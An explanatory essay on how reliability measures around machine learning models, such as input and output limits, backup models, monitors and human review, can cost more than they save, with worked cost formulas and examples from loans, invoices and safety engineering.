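# When Reliability Measures Make Machine Learning Systems Worse: Costs, Risks and How to Judge Them

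## What fault-handling measures are and when one is inappropriate

A machine learning system is software in which at least one component, the model, gets its behaviour from training data rather than from a programmer's instructions. In a bank's loan-approval system, for example, a model scores each application, and ordinary code collects the applicant's details, compares the score with a threshold and sends out the decision. A fault-handling measure is anything designers add to the system to detect, prevent or recover from the model's errors. In the loan system, this could be a rule that no loan may exceed a fixed sum, a second model that takes over when the first returns no score, or a clerk who reviews doubtful cases.

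Designers usually have a good reason for adding each of these measures. But each one is a new part that takes resources to run and can fail in its own ways, and some make the system worse.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the usual vocabulary, which comes from dependability engineering. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for a long time, and many errors never lead to a failure.

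Suppose one of the bank's web forms asks for monthly income, but the model expects annual income. This mismatch is a fault, and it has no effect until somebody uses the form. The model then receives one-twelfth of the applicant's true income and computes a score that is too low, which is an error. If the bank turns down a creditworthy applicant as a result, the system has failed. If her other details still put her above the threshold, or a clerk spots the odd figure, the error does not lead to a failure.

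Two ways of dealing with faults matter most here. Fault prevention keeps faults out of the system, for example by having the form's designers and the model's developers agree on a unit. Fault tolerance tries to avoid failures even when faults are present, first by detecting the error and then by recovering from it. Recovery can mean returning to a state saved before the error (rollback), moving to a new state free of it (rollforward), or having enough redundancy to mask it (compensation). In the loan system, a check detects errors by flagging implausibly low incomes, and a clerk recovers from them by phoning the applicant. Neither step is much use alone, because a flag changes no decisions unless someone acts on it, and the clerk needs the flag to know which applicants to phone.

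Avižienis and colleagues point out that when masking lets spare parts silently cover for broken ones, the system can use up its redundancy without anyone noticing until the last spare fails. They therefore say that practical designs generally combine masking with error detection.

### Why a learned component needs different treatment

A machine learning model can be wrong even when nothing in it is broken, because it is a statistical approximation. It may be right 99% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which inputs make up the other 1%. *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes learned components as faulty "not by design, but by paradigm", whereas engineers have traditionally blamed software faults on design mistakes, which somebody can in principle find and repair.

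Learning theory gives a more exact account of where the mistakes come from. It also uses the word "error" in a different sense, for a distance between two functions, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, are careful to note. Let $f$ be the target function, which takes each application to the right decision. Training involves three others:

- $h_{\theta^*}$, the function closest to $f$ that the chosen type of model can express;
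- $h_{\hat\theta}$, the best function obtainable from the training data at hand;
- $h_{\theta'}$, the function that the training algorithm actually found.

The gap between $f$ and $h_{\theta^*}$ is the approximation error, the gap between $h_{\theta^*}$ and $h_{\hat\theta}$ the estimation error, and the gap between $h_{\hat\theta}$ and $h_{\theta'}$ the optimisation error. If $d$ is a proper distance, the triangle inequality gives

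$$d(f, h_{\theta'}) \le d(f, h_{\theta^*}) + d(h_{\theta^*}, h_{\hat\theta}) + d(h_{\hat\theta}, h_{\theta'}).$$

More representative data can shrink the middle term and a better optimiser can shrink the last, but there is little reason to expect all three terms to vanish on any non-trivial problem. Even if they did, two applicants could submit identical forms and only one repay, so no function of the form alone would get both right. A distance measured over the whole space of applications also does not show which applications the model gets wrong.

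Prevention, which here mostly means building a more accurate model, helps only up to a point. Detection is harder because a wrong loan decision doesn't crash the system, and there is often no written specification to check it against. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, concludes that developers should treat every model as an unreliable component and design the rest of the system so that the model's mistakes do little harm. Updates are also riskier. An update to conventional software changes the code, whereas an update to a learned system may change the code, data and model together, and developers can't be sure how the retrained model behaves until it is in place.

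All this makes a strong general case for fault tolerance around models. It does not make the case for any particular measure.

### What five architects reported

Myllyaho and colleagues at the University of Helsinki interviewed five experienced software architects in October 2020 to find out how model mistakes show up in working systems. Each interview took about two hours. All five architects worked for Finnish companies with international operations, and they had worked on projects for banks, media houses and telecommunications firms. The researchers started with open questions, then showed the architects a set of designs drawn from the research literature and from conventional software. They asked whether each design made sense, whether the architects had used it, and whether they could use it.

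The architects described three kinds of misbehaviour. The simplest is a wrong input-output pair, where the application is in order but the decision is bad. The second starts with poor input data, such as empty or null fields, from which no model could produce a reliable score. The third is decay over time, which happens because prediction models "predict the past," as one architect put it. The model stays the same while the applicants change, until the training data no longer resemble them.

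They also named three sources:

- A buggy model, which produces wrong results by itself.
- Faulty integration, where the model is right and the software around it spoils the result. In one system an off-by-one mistake gave every user the predictions meant for the previous user.
- Misuse of the results, where model and software both work and people expect the wrong thing from them. A bank would be doing this if it priced mortgages with a score built for small consumer loans.

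Only the first of these is in the model, which matters when someone proposes a measure. In the off-by-one case, checking that predictions fall within a normal range would probably have passed nearly all of them, because each was a normal prediction for somebody.

How much a fault matters depends on the setting. An error in a medical device can kill a patient, while an error in a video recommender means, in one architect's words, "looking stupid". Another architect's system could register a user as both a man and a woman if the user liked sports and fashion, and this had caused no significant problems. A measure to catch that contradiction would have prevented very little harm.

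In the same paper, the researchers remark that inappropriate measures would "just add costs, or worse, add to the misbehaviour". They write this before presenting the interviews, while explaining why they want to ask which designs are useful, so it is not a result of the study. They did not compare any system with and without a measure. Some architects gave similar warnings, for instance that a limit based on a wrong assumption can shut out valid inputs, but these are judgements from experience, unsupported by failure counts.

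The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The sample of five is small, all the architects worked in Finland, and the researchers found them through existing contacts between university and industry. They stopped at five because the last interviews added little, and they don't claim statistical representativeness or a complete list of designs. The interviews also predate the spread of products built on large language models, so their account of common practice is out of date, although the kinds and sources of misbehaviour they describe seem less dated.

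### Wasteful and harmful measures

To turn the remark about added cost and added misbehaviour into something that a designer can check, one needs a comparison. Let $L_0$ be the expected loss from misbehaviour over some period without the measure, and $L_m$ the expected loss with it. The loss covers the whole system, so in the loan example it includes creditworthy applicants turned away as well as bad loans granted. A measure is wasteful if it costs something and $L_m$ is no lower than $L_0$. It is harmful if $L_m$ is higher than $L_0$. (A harmful measure that costs anything is therefore wasteful too, but it is the worse problem of the two.)

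Whether a measure is harmful or wasteful depends on its expected effects, so a single case can't settle the question. A cap on loan size isn't harmful just because it once blocks a good loan, and a checker that once catches a serious mistake may still be wasteful.

A designer also needs two baselines, the system without the measure and the system with a simpler measure, because a measure can improve on the first and still do worse than the second. Suppose wrong decisions cost the bank €100,000 a month. A cap on loan size, which takes a few lines of code, would reduce this to €60,000. A second model that checks every decision would reduce it to €70,000 and need a team to maintain it. Before paying the team, the bank would save €30,000 a month by using the second model instead of doing nothing, but lose €10,000 a month by using it instead of the cap. If running both reduced the loss to €55,000,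 adding the second model to the cap would save only €5,000 a month.

A measure may fail because it was wrong for the problem or because it has a bug. Avižienis and colleagues make this distinction in terms of coverage, their word for how effective a fault tolerance technique is. Coverage can fall short because the mechanism itself contains development faults, or because the designers assumed different faults from the ones that occur. In the second case, either a component fails in a way they had not allowed for, or components they assumed were independent fail together.

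The loan system could have either problem. If the check for implausible incomes confuses monthly and annual figures, the measure is well chosen but badly built, and the remedy is to fix it. If the bank runs two copies of the same model and compares their outputs, the measure is badly chosen. The comparison can expose a faulty server, but when the model is wrong, both copies make the same error. Debugging can't change that, so the remedy is to remove or replace the measure. If an evaluation reports only that "the safeguard didn't work", readers can't tell which remedy is needed.

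A designer can assume the worst about how components fail, including that they give different wrong answers to different parts of the system. This covers more cases but requires more redundancy and more complicated mechanisms, which Avižienis and colleagues warn can make the system less dependable overall. The mechanisms can also fail, so they need protection of their own.

### Reliability and safety

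A measure can work exactly as its designers intended and still be harmful if they chose the wrong goal. Usually, they have confused reliability with safety. Reliability is about how rarely a component fails to meet its specification, while safety is about how rarely and how badly the system hurts someone.

Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, illustrates the difference with a pressure tank. Raising the tank's burst pressure relative to its working pressure makes a rupture less likely, but it often introduces new dangers of an explosion or a chemical reaction if the tank does rupture. *Safety* retells the example with a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls give way less often, but when they do, the pressure is higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high would make the system safer, even with thinner, less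 reliable walls.

The expected loss from a rupture is its probability times the damage it does. In a made-up example, since neither source gives figures, if thicker walls halved the probability and tripled the damage, the expected loss would rise by half. An engineer who tracked only the number of ruptures would still record a success. A bank could similarly increase its expected loss by adopting a more accurate model, if the improvement persuaded it to stop reviewing its largest loans.

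Leveson also describes an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England in which a fault-handling rule played the central part. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. Its programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added catalyst to the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted, and the contents went into the atmosphere.

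No component failed in this accident, and the rule ran as specified. Freezing everything was a bad choice in a state where safety depended on a change already under way, though it may well have been the cautious choice in many other states of the plant. Leveson's remedy is to open the water valve before the catalyst valve, which requires no additional safeguard. One accident doesn't settle whether the rule was harmful on average, but it shows that testing the rule against its specification could not have found the problem.

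### Whether safeguards themselves cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow (1999) took the worry much further in *Normal Accidents*, first published in 1984. He argues that the usual engineering response to danger, adding warnings and safeguards, fails because complexity makes failures inevitable, and that such precautions may create new categories of accident by adding to the complexity. Two properties make a system prone to this. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly changes others, leaving no time to work out what is happening.

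One of his examples is the 1966 accident at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Researchers who studied what they called high-reliability organisations replied to Perrow. They looked at two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, the management of electricity grids, and firefighting teams, all of which they regarded as complex and tightly coupled, and reported very few accidents. They credited this to shared priorities, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and extensive use of redundancy. They therefore recommend redundancy, which Perrow blames for accidents.

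Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, think that both sides go wrong, though they are not neutral, since they promote an approach of their own. They object that the organisations the high-reliability researchers studied were not tightly coupled to begin with. Air traffic control splits the sky into sectors with limited contact between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its landings. The researchers also described organisations with nearly full technical knowledge of their operations, which is close to the opposite of interactive complexity. Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that redundancy adds complexity, but say that he treats it as the only way to make a system safer. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material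 with a harmless one, loosen the links between parts, or shape two plugs so that nobody can swap them, and many of these changes make a system simpler.

The objection to Perrow's conclusion seems right, but it doesn't refute his narrower point that a safeguard can start an accident, as one did at Fermi. Examples of this kind can't show whether safeguards cause more accidents than they prevent, because they leave out the accidents that similar devices prevented. The good record of the high-reliability organisations is only limited reassurance about learned components, since it depends on technical knowledge that nobody has of a model's mistakes. Designers more often have a choice about coupling. A bank can hold each loan decision overnight to allow time to catch an error, but the designer of an automated vehicle mostly can't add such a delay.

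### Kinds of measure

The measures that designers put around learned components are mostly of these kinds:

- Input checks reject or adjust data that the model is unlikely to handle well.
- Output checks and limits block or trim results outside an acceptable range.
- Distribution monitoring alerts developers when inputs or outputs drift from their usual pattern.
- Backup models and voting bring in other models to replace or outvote the main one.
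- Retries repeat a request that failed or returned something unusable.
- Default answers and fallback software put something simpler in place of the model's output.
- Emergency actions move a machine towards a safer state, for example by stopping a vehicle.
- Human review passes doubtful or important cases to a person.
- Robustness training, strictly a form of fault prevention, makes the model less sensitive to disturbed inputs.

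## Deciding whether a measure is worth its cost

A designer choosing among these measures should first identify the misbehaviour, then estimate how often it happens and how much harm it does, then pick a measure that acts on it, and finally compare the system with and without that measure. This order helps designers avoid adding a second model or a human reviewer just because it sounds prudent.

### Naming the misbehaviour

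*Safety* recommends much the same order for dangerous systems. Developers identify the hazards, look for root causes, design a mitigation for each hazard, and collect evidence that it works. They can start from a component and ask what a wrong prediction could lead to, or start from a harm and trace it back to its causes. In the chapter's example, a delivery robot drives too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The fault may lie in the pedestrian model, the speed controller or the brakes, and checking the model's output would not fix faulty brakes.

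A precise name also keeps a team from paying for the wrong remedy. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) gives an example from self-correction, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answer without outside help. Researchers usually score such answers with a program that extracts the final result and marks the answer wrong if it can't find one, however good the reasoning was. The paper separates the change in accuracy after revision into a part due to content, where the program could read both the original and revised answers, and a part due to format. Nearly all of the change came from format. A team with this problem needs a stricter output format, which should cost much less than having the model answer everything twice.

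Estimates of frequency and loss can often be rough. *Safety* ranks hazards by likelihood times severity, and says that categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to show which hazards need attention first. Rough categories can also rule out some measures, such as one that catches frequent errors nobody minds.

### Matching a measure to the misbehaviour

Myllyaho and colleagues turned their interviews with architects into a guide to which pattern suits which problem. One pattern, the input switch, is a rule written in advance that sends each type of input to the model best suited to it. Another, the multi-armed bandit, splits requests among several models and gradually sends more of them to whichever does best.

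This table summarizes the guide. If the researchers don't name a blind spot for a pattern, the "Misses" column gives one that follows from the pattern's design.

| Pattern | Helps with | Misses | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on inputs | Empty, broken or out-of-range data | Drift, and wrong answers to normal-looking inputs | Single outputs must be accurate and bad fields cause trouble |
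| Novelty check on inputs | Gaps in the training data, and drift that brings new kinds of input | Drift within familiar ranges | Training data is hard to collect |
| Monitoring of input distribution | Drift, and failing data sources | Single errors | Users or surroundings change, or data sources are unreliable |
| Hard limits on outputs | Absurd or forbidden results | Wrong results within the limits | Business or safety rules fix an acceptable range |
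| Monitoring of output distribution | Drift | Single errors | Inputs change over time and developers can see the outputs |
| A different model as backup | Missing outputs, and errors already detected | Undetected errors | The system must be highly dependable and simpler fallbacks won't do |
| Input switch | Wrong answers on input types that suit another model | Inputs the designers know little about | Inputs fall into clear types |
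| Multi-armed bandit | Drift, and faulty new models | Single errors | Conditions change and several models already exist |
| Voting | Surprising single errors | Errors that most of the models share | The team has strong data-science skills |
| Default outputs, alerts and other simple fallbacks | Errors already detected | Undetected errors | Nearly always, as a last resort |

The researchers rate hard limits and simple fallbacks as needing few resources, and anything that uses several models as needing many. Hard limits on inputs require specific knowledge of the model, while limits on outputs require specific knowledge of the field. The architects saw little use in monitoring the computing resources a model uses, except during development. The researchers make no recommendation about monitoring the activity of individual nodes in a neural network, because too few of the architects had tried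 it.

Knowing what each measure misses rules out many bad matches between measures and problems. The average age of a bank's loan applicants could rise by ten years without any application breaking an age limit, so a limit is the wrong measure for drift. Monitoring the distribution of ages would show the change, but it would not stop any individual bad loan. Backup models and default outputs need something else to detect the error first.

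Two systems with the same error rate may need different designs. For a video recommender whose main threat is decay, Myllyaho and colleagues suggest a bandit rather than having models vote on every output or trying to catch every poor recommendation. Clicks soon show which model is doing well, and a dull suggestion in the meantime does little harm. They think voting could be better for a brain tumour detector, because designers should prevent as many wrong outputs as possible and because they expect less drift, as human brains are quite similar to one another. A bandit would also have to send some patients to a weaker model to learn that it was weaker. The assumption about drift is questionable, because the images also change when a hospital buys a new scanner.

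### The net benefit per request

Once a measure fits the problem, the designer can estimate whether it pays. Suppose a company uses a model to read the amount due from scanned invoices. A check flags doubtful readings, and a clerk types in those amounts by hand. The net benefit of the check per request is

$$B = p\,d\,(L - R) - (1 - p)\,f\,R - c - h$$

where

- $p$ is the model's error rate;
- $d$ is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check catches;
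- $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags;
- $L$ is the loss from an uncaught error;
- $R$ is the loss from the fallback, here the clerk's time;
- $c$ is the running cost per request;
- $h$ is the expected harm per request from failures of the measure itself.

When the check catches an error, the company pays $R$ instead of $L$, saving $L - R$. A false alarm costs the company $R$ and saves it nothing.

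In this invented example, a company processes one million invoices, with an error rate of 1%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. An uncaught error costs \$10, the clerk costs \$1 per flagged invoice, the check costs \$0.01 per invoice to run, and $h$ is zero. The model misreads 10,000 invoices and the check catches 8,000 of them, which saves \$9 each, or \$72,000. The check also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 correct readings, which costs \$49,500. Running it costs another \$10,000, so the company gains \$12,500.

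Only 8,000 of the 57,500 alarms are real, so the clerk will find nothing wrong with about six out of seven flagged invoices. The check still yields a gain because each caught error saves nine times what a false alarm costs, but the gain is small. It disappears if the detection rate is below about 66% or the false-alarm rate is above about 6.3%. It also disappears if the check causes one outage per million invoices that costs more than \$12,500, so setting $h$ to zero favors the check.

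A simpler measure may do better, as with the bank's cap on loan size. For example, a rule could flag any amount more than ten times the supplier's usual bill. If it caught only 30% of the errors, flagged 0.1% of correct readings and cost almost nothing to run, it would gain about \$26,000, twice as much as the check. Adding the check to the rule would then lose about \$9,000, assuming the check kept the same detection and false-alarm rates on the remaining readings. The rule would already have caught 3,000 of the errors, leaving too few for the check to recover the cost of its false alarms.

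*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines three similar quantities. Safety Gain is the benefit of a monitor, roughly $p\,d\,(L-R)$. Residual Hazard is the danger that remains with the monitor in place, roughly $p\,(1-d)\,L$. Availability Cost is the performance the monitor takes away, roughly $(1-p)\,f\,R$.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports the same measures for a vision system that helps aircraft land. Without monitors, about 20% of the test images led to errors. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an Availability Cost of about 0.3. If the 20% and the 0.3 are both shares of all images, the monitors dealt with errors in about 10% of images and needlessly discarded about 30%. They are then worth having only if a correct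 rejection does more than three times as much good as a needless one does harm. That may well be true for a landing aircraft, but it is true for few systems that read invoices.

### When the model improves

Now suppose the company installs a better model, which misreads only 0.5% of invoices, and keeps the same check. The check now catches 4,000 errors and saves \$36,000. False alarms rise slightly, to 49,750, because there are more correct readings to flag. After running costs, the check loses \$23,750 per million invoices. Even if it caught every error, it would lose money with a 5% false-alarm rate.

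Setting $B$ to zero gives the error rate at which the check breaks even:

$$p^* = \frac{f R + c + h}{d\,(L - R) + f R}$$

With these figures, the check breaks even at an error rate of about 0.83%, or about 0.69% without the running cost. Between the two rates, the check reduces the loss from misbehaviour by less than it costs to run. Below 0.69% it is harmful in the sense defined earlier, because its false alarms cause more loss than it prevents.

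The total cost per million invoices, in dollars, shows why nobody may notice:

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, 1% errors | 100,000 | 87,500 |
| New model, 0.5% errors | 50,000 | 73,750 |

When the company upgrades the model and leaves the check running, its costs fall from \$87,500 to \$73,750. Removing the check would save another \$23,750, but the company will find this out only if it repeats the comparison after the upgrade.

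This calculation keeps the detection rate fixed, which may overstate the check's value, since the errors that remain after an upgrade may be harder to detect or correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared how three language models revised their own answers. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and GPT-3.5 was long out of date by then, but the result is consistent with better models making fewer of the easy mistakes.

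The same study found that noticing an error and fixing it are largely separate abilities. GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors, three times as many as it corrected. Using a detection rate in the formula therefore assumes that the fallback fixes the errors the check catches. A clerk who has the invoice will probably fix them, but a model asked to try again often fails to.

Self-correction can also spoil right answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), revision improved results overall, though less for Gemini Pro than for weaker models. Revision turned right answers wrong at a rate of at most 2.1% on SAT questions and up to 13.25% on two harder benchmarks. A strong model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If a model is right 94% of the time and repairs 16.7% of its errors, the repairs add one percentage point to its accuracy, but spoiling just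 over 1% of its right answers cancels that gain.

Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with software tools, often face this problem because they change models frequently. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that the software around a model, including guardrails, contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. It advises developers to consider what they can remove. Anthropic sells the models, so it has an interest in this advice, but the invoice example leads to the same conclusion. But if invoices change and the error rate rises above 0.83% again, a check that the company rightly removed becomes worth having again.

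### Where an average misleads

The formula multiplies averages, and an average can hide a rare catastrophe. An average loss of \$10 per error could mean that all 10,000 errors cost \$10 each, or that 9,999 cost nothing and one costs \$100,000. In the second case, the check gains \$32,500 if it catches the expensive error and loses \$67,500 if it misses it. If it has an 80% chance of catching that error, its average gain is still \$12,500, but a check that developers built from common mistakes may have almost no chance of catching a rare one. The designer should give the catastrophic error its own detection rate and loss, and calculate its contribution separately. If the loss would bankrupt the company or kill someone, the designer should not base the decision on an average at all.

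The error rate may also be uncertain. If the company knows only that it is between 0.5% and 1.5%, the result could be anywhere from a loss of \$23,750 to a gain of \$48,750. Reporting only a figure from the middle of that range would overstate how much is known. Live data can narrow the range, as the discussion of testing below explains.

Even a well-measured error rate can hide large differences between inputs. Suppose 90% of the invoices are printed, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are handwritten, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall rate is still 1%, and checking every invoice still gains \$12,500. But checking only the handwritten ones gains \$33,875, nearly three times as much, because checking the printed ones loses \$21,375.

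Finally, false alarms may harm people who don't benefit when the measure catches an error. In the example, $R$ covers only the clerk's time. If each referral also delays a payment and costs the supplier 50 cents, the company still gains \$12,500 per million invoices, but the company and its suppliers together lose \$16,250. Similarly, a bank's fraud check inconveniences the honest customers it holds up. A designer can include outsiders' costs in $R$, but finding out whether the same few people bear them every time requires looking separately at whom the check flags.

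### What a measure costs to build and keep

The running cost of one cent in the example stands for a good deal of engineering work. The main items are these:

- Building. Developers have to write the check, connect it to the system and provide a fallback. The architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed said that redundant models always take time and money that many companies, especially new ones, can't spare. Two of them thought that tools which train many models automatically could reduce the cost.
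- Labelled failures. A checker that is itself a model has to learn from outputs known to be wrong, and a good model produces few. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 1,000 failures means reviewing about 100,000 outputs. The architects warned that developers may have to break the main model on purpose to get enough examples, and its mistakes may then look different from the ones it makes when working normally.
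- Validating the checker. Without separate tests of the checker, nobody knows its detection and false-alarm rates.
- Computing. A hard limit costs almost nothing. At the other extreme, testing whether a prediction stays the same under every small change to the input can cost as much as several thousand runs of the model, according to *Safety*.
- Delay. If the check runs before the system responds, every user waits for it, including the 99% whose answers were right. A study of 150 incidents, which comes up below with retries and fallbacks, measured the delay and memory that such measures add.
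- Maintenance. Someone has to update the limits, retrain the checker and answer its alarms for as long as the system runs.

Some of these costs are one-time, and others recur with every request. If the invoice check cost \$50,000 to build, the company would need to process four million invoices to earn that back, assuming the model didn't improve in the meantime.

Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, propose a similar calculation for AI agents. They add up the costs of evaluation, monitoring, retries, handing cases to people, revalidation after changes, delay, text processing by the model, and security, then divide by the number of completed transactions. They call the result a "stochastic tax" because it is the cost of keeping unpredictable behaviour within bounds. Dividing by completed transactions is sensible because the figure then rises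 when a measure stops more transactions from finishing. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, and one of its three authors works for an AI company.

It describes an insurance workflow that one author observed, in which separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. Each agent added delay and another point of failure, and changing one could mean revalidating the whole chain. The authors suggest that the economical fix in such cases may be to run the agents in parallel instead of adding another wrapper.

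### Technical debt

Maintenance is the easiest of these costs to underestimate. In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the term "technical debt" for the future work developers create for themselves by choosing a quick solution. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) applied the term to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They argued from experience at Google that these systems are quick to build and expensive to maintain, because changing one input, setting or data source can alter how the model uses everything else.

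Changes to a model can undermine fault-handling measures. A manually set threshold may become invalid when the model learns from new data. Combining several models works well when their errors are unrelated, so improving one model can make the combination worse if its remaining errors now coincide with those of the others.

"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" also describes "correction cascades". Suppose a bank's loan model does badly in a new region, and instead of retraining it, the bank trains a small second model to adjust its scores. The second model learns to compensate for the first one's mistakes. If someone later fixes those mistakes, the adjustment remains and makes the scores worse. When several corrections are stacked, improving any one part can make the whole system worse, which the paper calls an improvement deadlock. It suggests either giving the original model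 the information it needs to handle the new cases or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

Sculley and colleagues recommend some safeguards. One is to limit the actions a system can take, such as with a cap on how many messages it may mark as spam, as long as the limits are broad enough not to trigger without reason. Another is live monitoring with automatic responses. They object to complexity that brings little benefit, and say that a tiny gain in accuracy rarely justifies a massive increase in it.

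The 2015 paper reports no measurements of debt and acknowledges that the metaphor supplies no strict metric. Later researchers have counted comments in which programmers admit taking a shortcut. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 318 machine learning projects with 318 other projects, which found twice the density of such comments in the machine learning group. This fits the 2015 paper's argument, but the counts also depend on how candid programmers are, and the comparison did not single out fault-handling measures. Hydari and colleagues see a newer version of the correction cascade in language-model products, where teams keep adding instructions to a prompt until nobody can safely edit it. They suggest moving some of those instructions into deterministic checks, so in this case adding a measure can reduce the debt.

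### Side effects on other qualities

A measure can also change qualities of the system that the formula leaves out. In *Architectural tactics to achieve quality attributes of machine-learning-enabled systems*, Indykov, Strüber and Wohlrab (2025) reviewed 206 sources and identified 16 architectural tactics, which are general design decisions meant to improve a particular quality. They assessed the tactics against ten qualities, such as security, accuracy and fairness, and recorded 85 potential trade-offs.

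Of the 85 trade-offs in the review's published matrix, 53 are mainly positive, 22 mainly negative and 10 mixed, so "trade-off" is a misleading word for many of them. Twenty of the 85 are effects on the quality the tactic was meant to improve. The other 65 are side effects, and 34 of those are positive. The review therefore gives no support to the idea that safeguards usually harm other qualities. The exception is the use of computing resources, where six of the eight recorded side effects are negative.

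Intrusion detection, which looks for attacks on the system, can also catch ordinary faults and improve the data, but the neural networks it uses need a lot of computing power and make the system harder to explain. Encryption protects data from corruption as well as theft, but it adds delay and, in one source, slightly lowers accuracy. Automated bias mitigation makes results fairer but can remove patterns that the model needs. Involving human experts helps with explanation, fairness and data quality. Its effect on security is mixed, because people can spot weaknesses but are also unpredictable.

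Indykov and colleagues did not take into account how large these effects are, and treated all qualities as equally important. A zero in the matrix means that they found too little evidence, not that they found no effect. A designer can use the matrix as a reminder to check how a proposed intrusion detector will affect response times, but finding out requires measurements on the system itself.

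## Checks on inputs and outputs, and the harm done by false alarms

A check that misses an error usually leaves the system no worse off than having no check, apart from the running cost, but a check that stops something that was fine causes a new failure. In the invoice example, these false alarms cost the company more than two-thirds of what the check saved.

### Hard limits and clipping

To set a hard limit, a designer writes down an acceptable range for a value, and the software rejects anything outside it. This assumes that the designer knows the range and that it won't change.

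The architects whom Myllyaho and colleagues interviewed approved of limits that keep out unusable data, such as null values or the histories of viewers who have watched too few videos for a recommender to learn their taste. They were wary of going much further, because a limit based on a wrong assumption can break the system when the data or the model changes. For example, a bank might assume that nobody asks to borrow more than €500,000 to buy a flat, and reject larger requests as typing mistakes. After ten years of rising prices, the rule would turn away ordinary buyers. Retraining the model on recent loans wouldn't help, because the rule would still reject these applications before they reached the model, and they would never become training data.

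Clipping replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest permitted one. In the architects' banking example, nobody may know how a model behaves when an applicant's income is exceptionally high, so the bank can replace that income with a figure that is "high enough" and known to work. But the difference between the two figures may matter to the decision. If the bank clips incomes at €300,000 and an applicant who earns €3 million a year asks to borrow €2 million, the loan appears to be nearly seven times her annual income instead of two-thirds of it.

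Clipping can also hide a fault. If another applicant enters his income in cents, €45,000 arrives as 4,500,000. Clipping turns the figure into €300,000, which nobody is likely to question, whereas a hard limit would reject the form and he would correct it.

The code that applies a limit can also corrupt the input. The architects pointed out that developers may not notice this in Python, a common language for machine learning, because it works out the type of each value only while the program runs. Suppose the income and the €300,000 cap both arrive as text. Python then compares them character by character, as a dictionary orders words, and ranks "45000" above "300000" because 4 comes after 3. An instruction to take the smaller value therefore raises an income of €45,000 to €300,000 and leaves one of €2,500,000 unchanged, and the program reports no error.

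The architects found limits on outputs more useful than limits on inputs. Executives may refuse to approve an automatic pricing model that has no floor or ceiling, and a booking system should never put two passengers in one seat. But the architects advised against limits beyond such business rules and obvious mistakes, since designers who restrict the results too tightly may get only the results they wanted. If a shop keeps its model's prices within 10% of last year's, and demand for a product collapses, the model may correctly calculate a 40% cut, but the shop will cut the price by only 10%. A designer can spot this problem by counting how often the limit takes effect, because if it does so every day, the limit is setting the prices instead of the model.

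Limits on outputs miss drift, just as limits on applicants' ages do. In the architects' example, a loan system that used to approve 50% of applications suddenly approves all of them, and the limits don't catch the change because each approval is a permitted output. Monitoring the distribution of outputs would show the change, but it can also raise false alarms, since the bank may have attracted better applicants. Developers can't monitor the distribution if the model runs on customers' devices and they can't see the results.

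One architect, whose system made predictions about visitors, could occasionally compare its predictions about registered users with what those users had put in their profiles. This comparison measures errors directly instead of inferring them from a change in the statistics, although registered users may differ from other visitors.

### How false alarms add up

Limits are cheap, so designers tend to accumulate them. Take five checks that each wrongly flag 2% of good requests, in a system that stops a request if any check flags it. If the checks are independent, a good request passes all five with probability $0.98^5 \approx 0.904$, so the system stops about 9.6% of good requests. In general, $n$ independent checks with a false-alarm rate of $f$ stop a share

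$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

of good requests. Ten such checks would stop 18.3%. To keep the total at 2% with five checks, the designer would have to get each one down to about 0.4%.

Real checks are seldom independent. The total could range from 2%, if all five flagged the same good requests, to 10%, if no two flagged the same one, so independence is close to the worst case. But when checks overlap, the same unusual customers fail every check, and removing one check doesn't help them.

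The later checks also catch fewer errors for each false alarm. Suppose that 1% of requests lead to wrong outputs and that each check independently catches half of the errors that reach it. Per million requests, the first check catches 5,000 errors and stops 19,800 good requests, or about four false alarms per error caught. Only 625 errors reach the fifth check, which catches about 312 of them and stops another 18,300 good requests, or about 58 false alarms per error caught. A team that tested each check separately would measure the same detection and false-alarm rates for both, so it would have no reason to think the fifth was worse.

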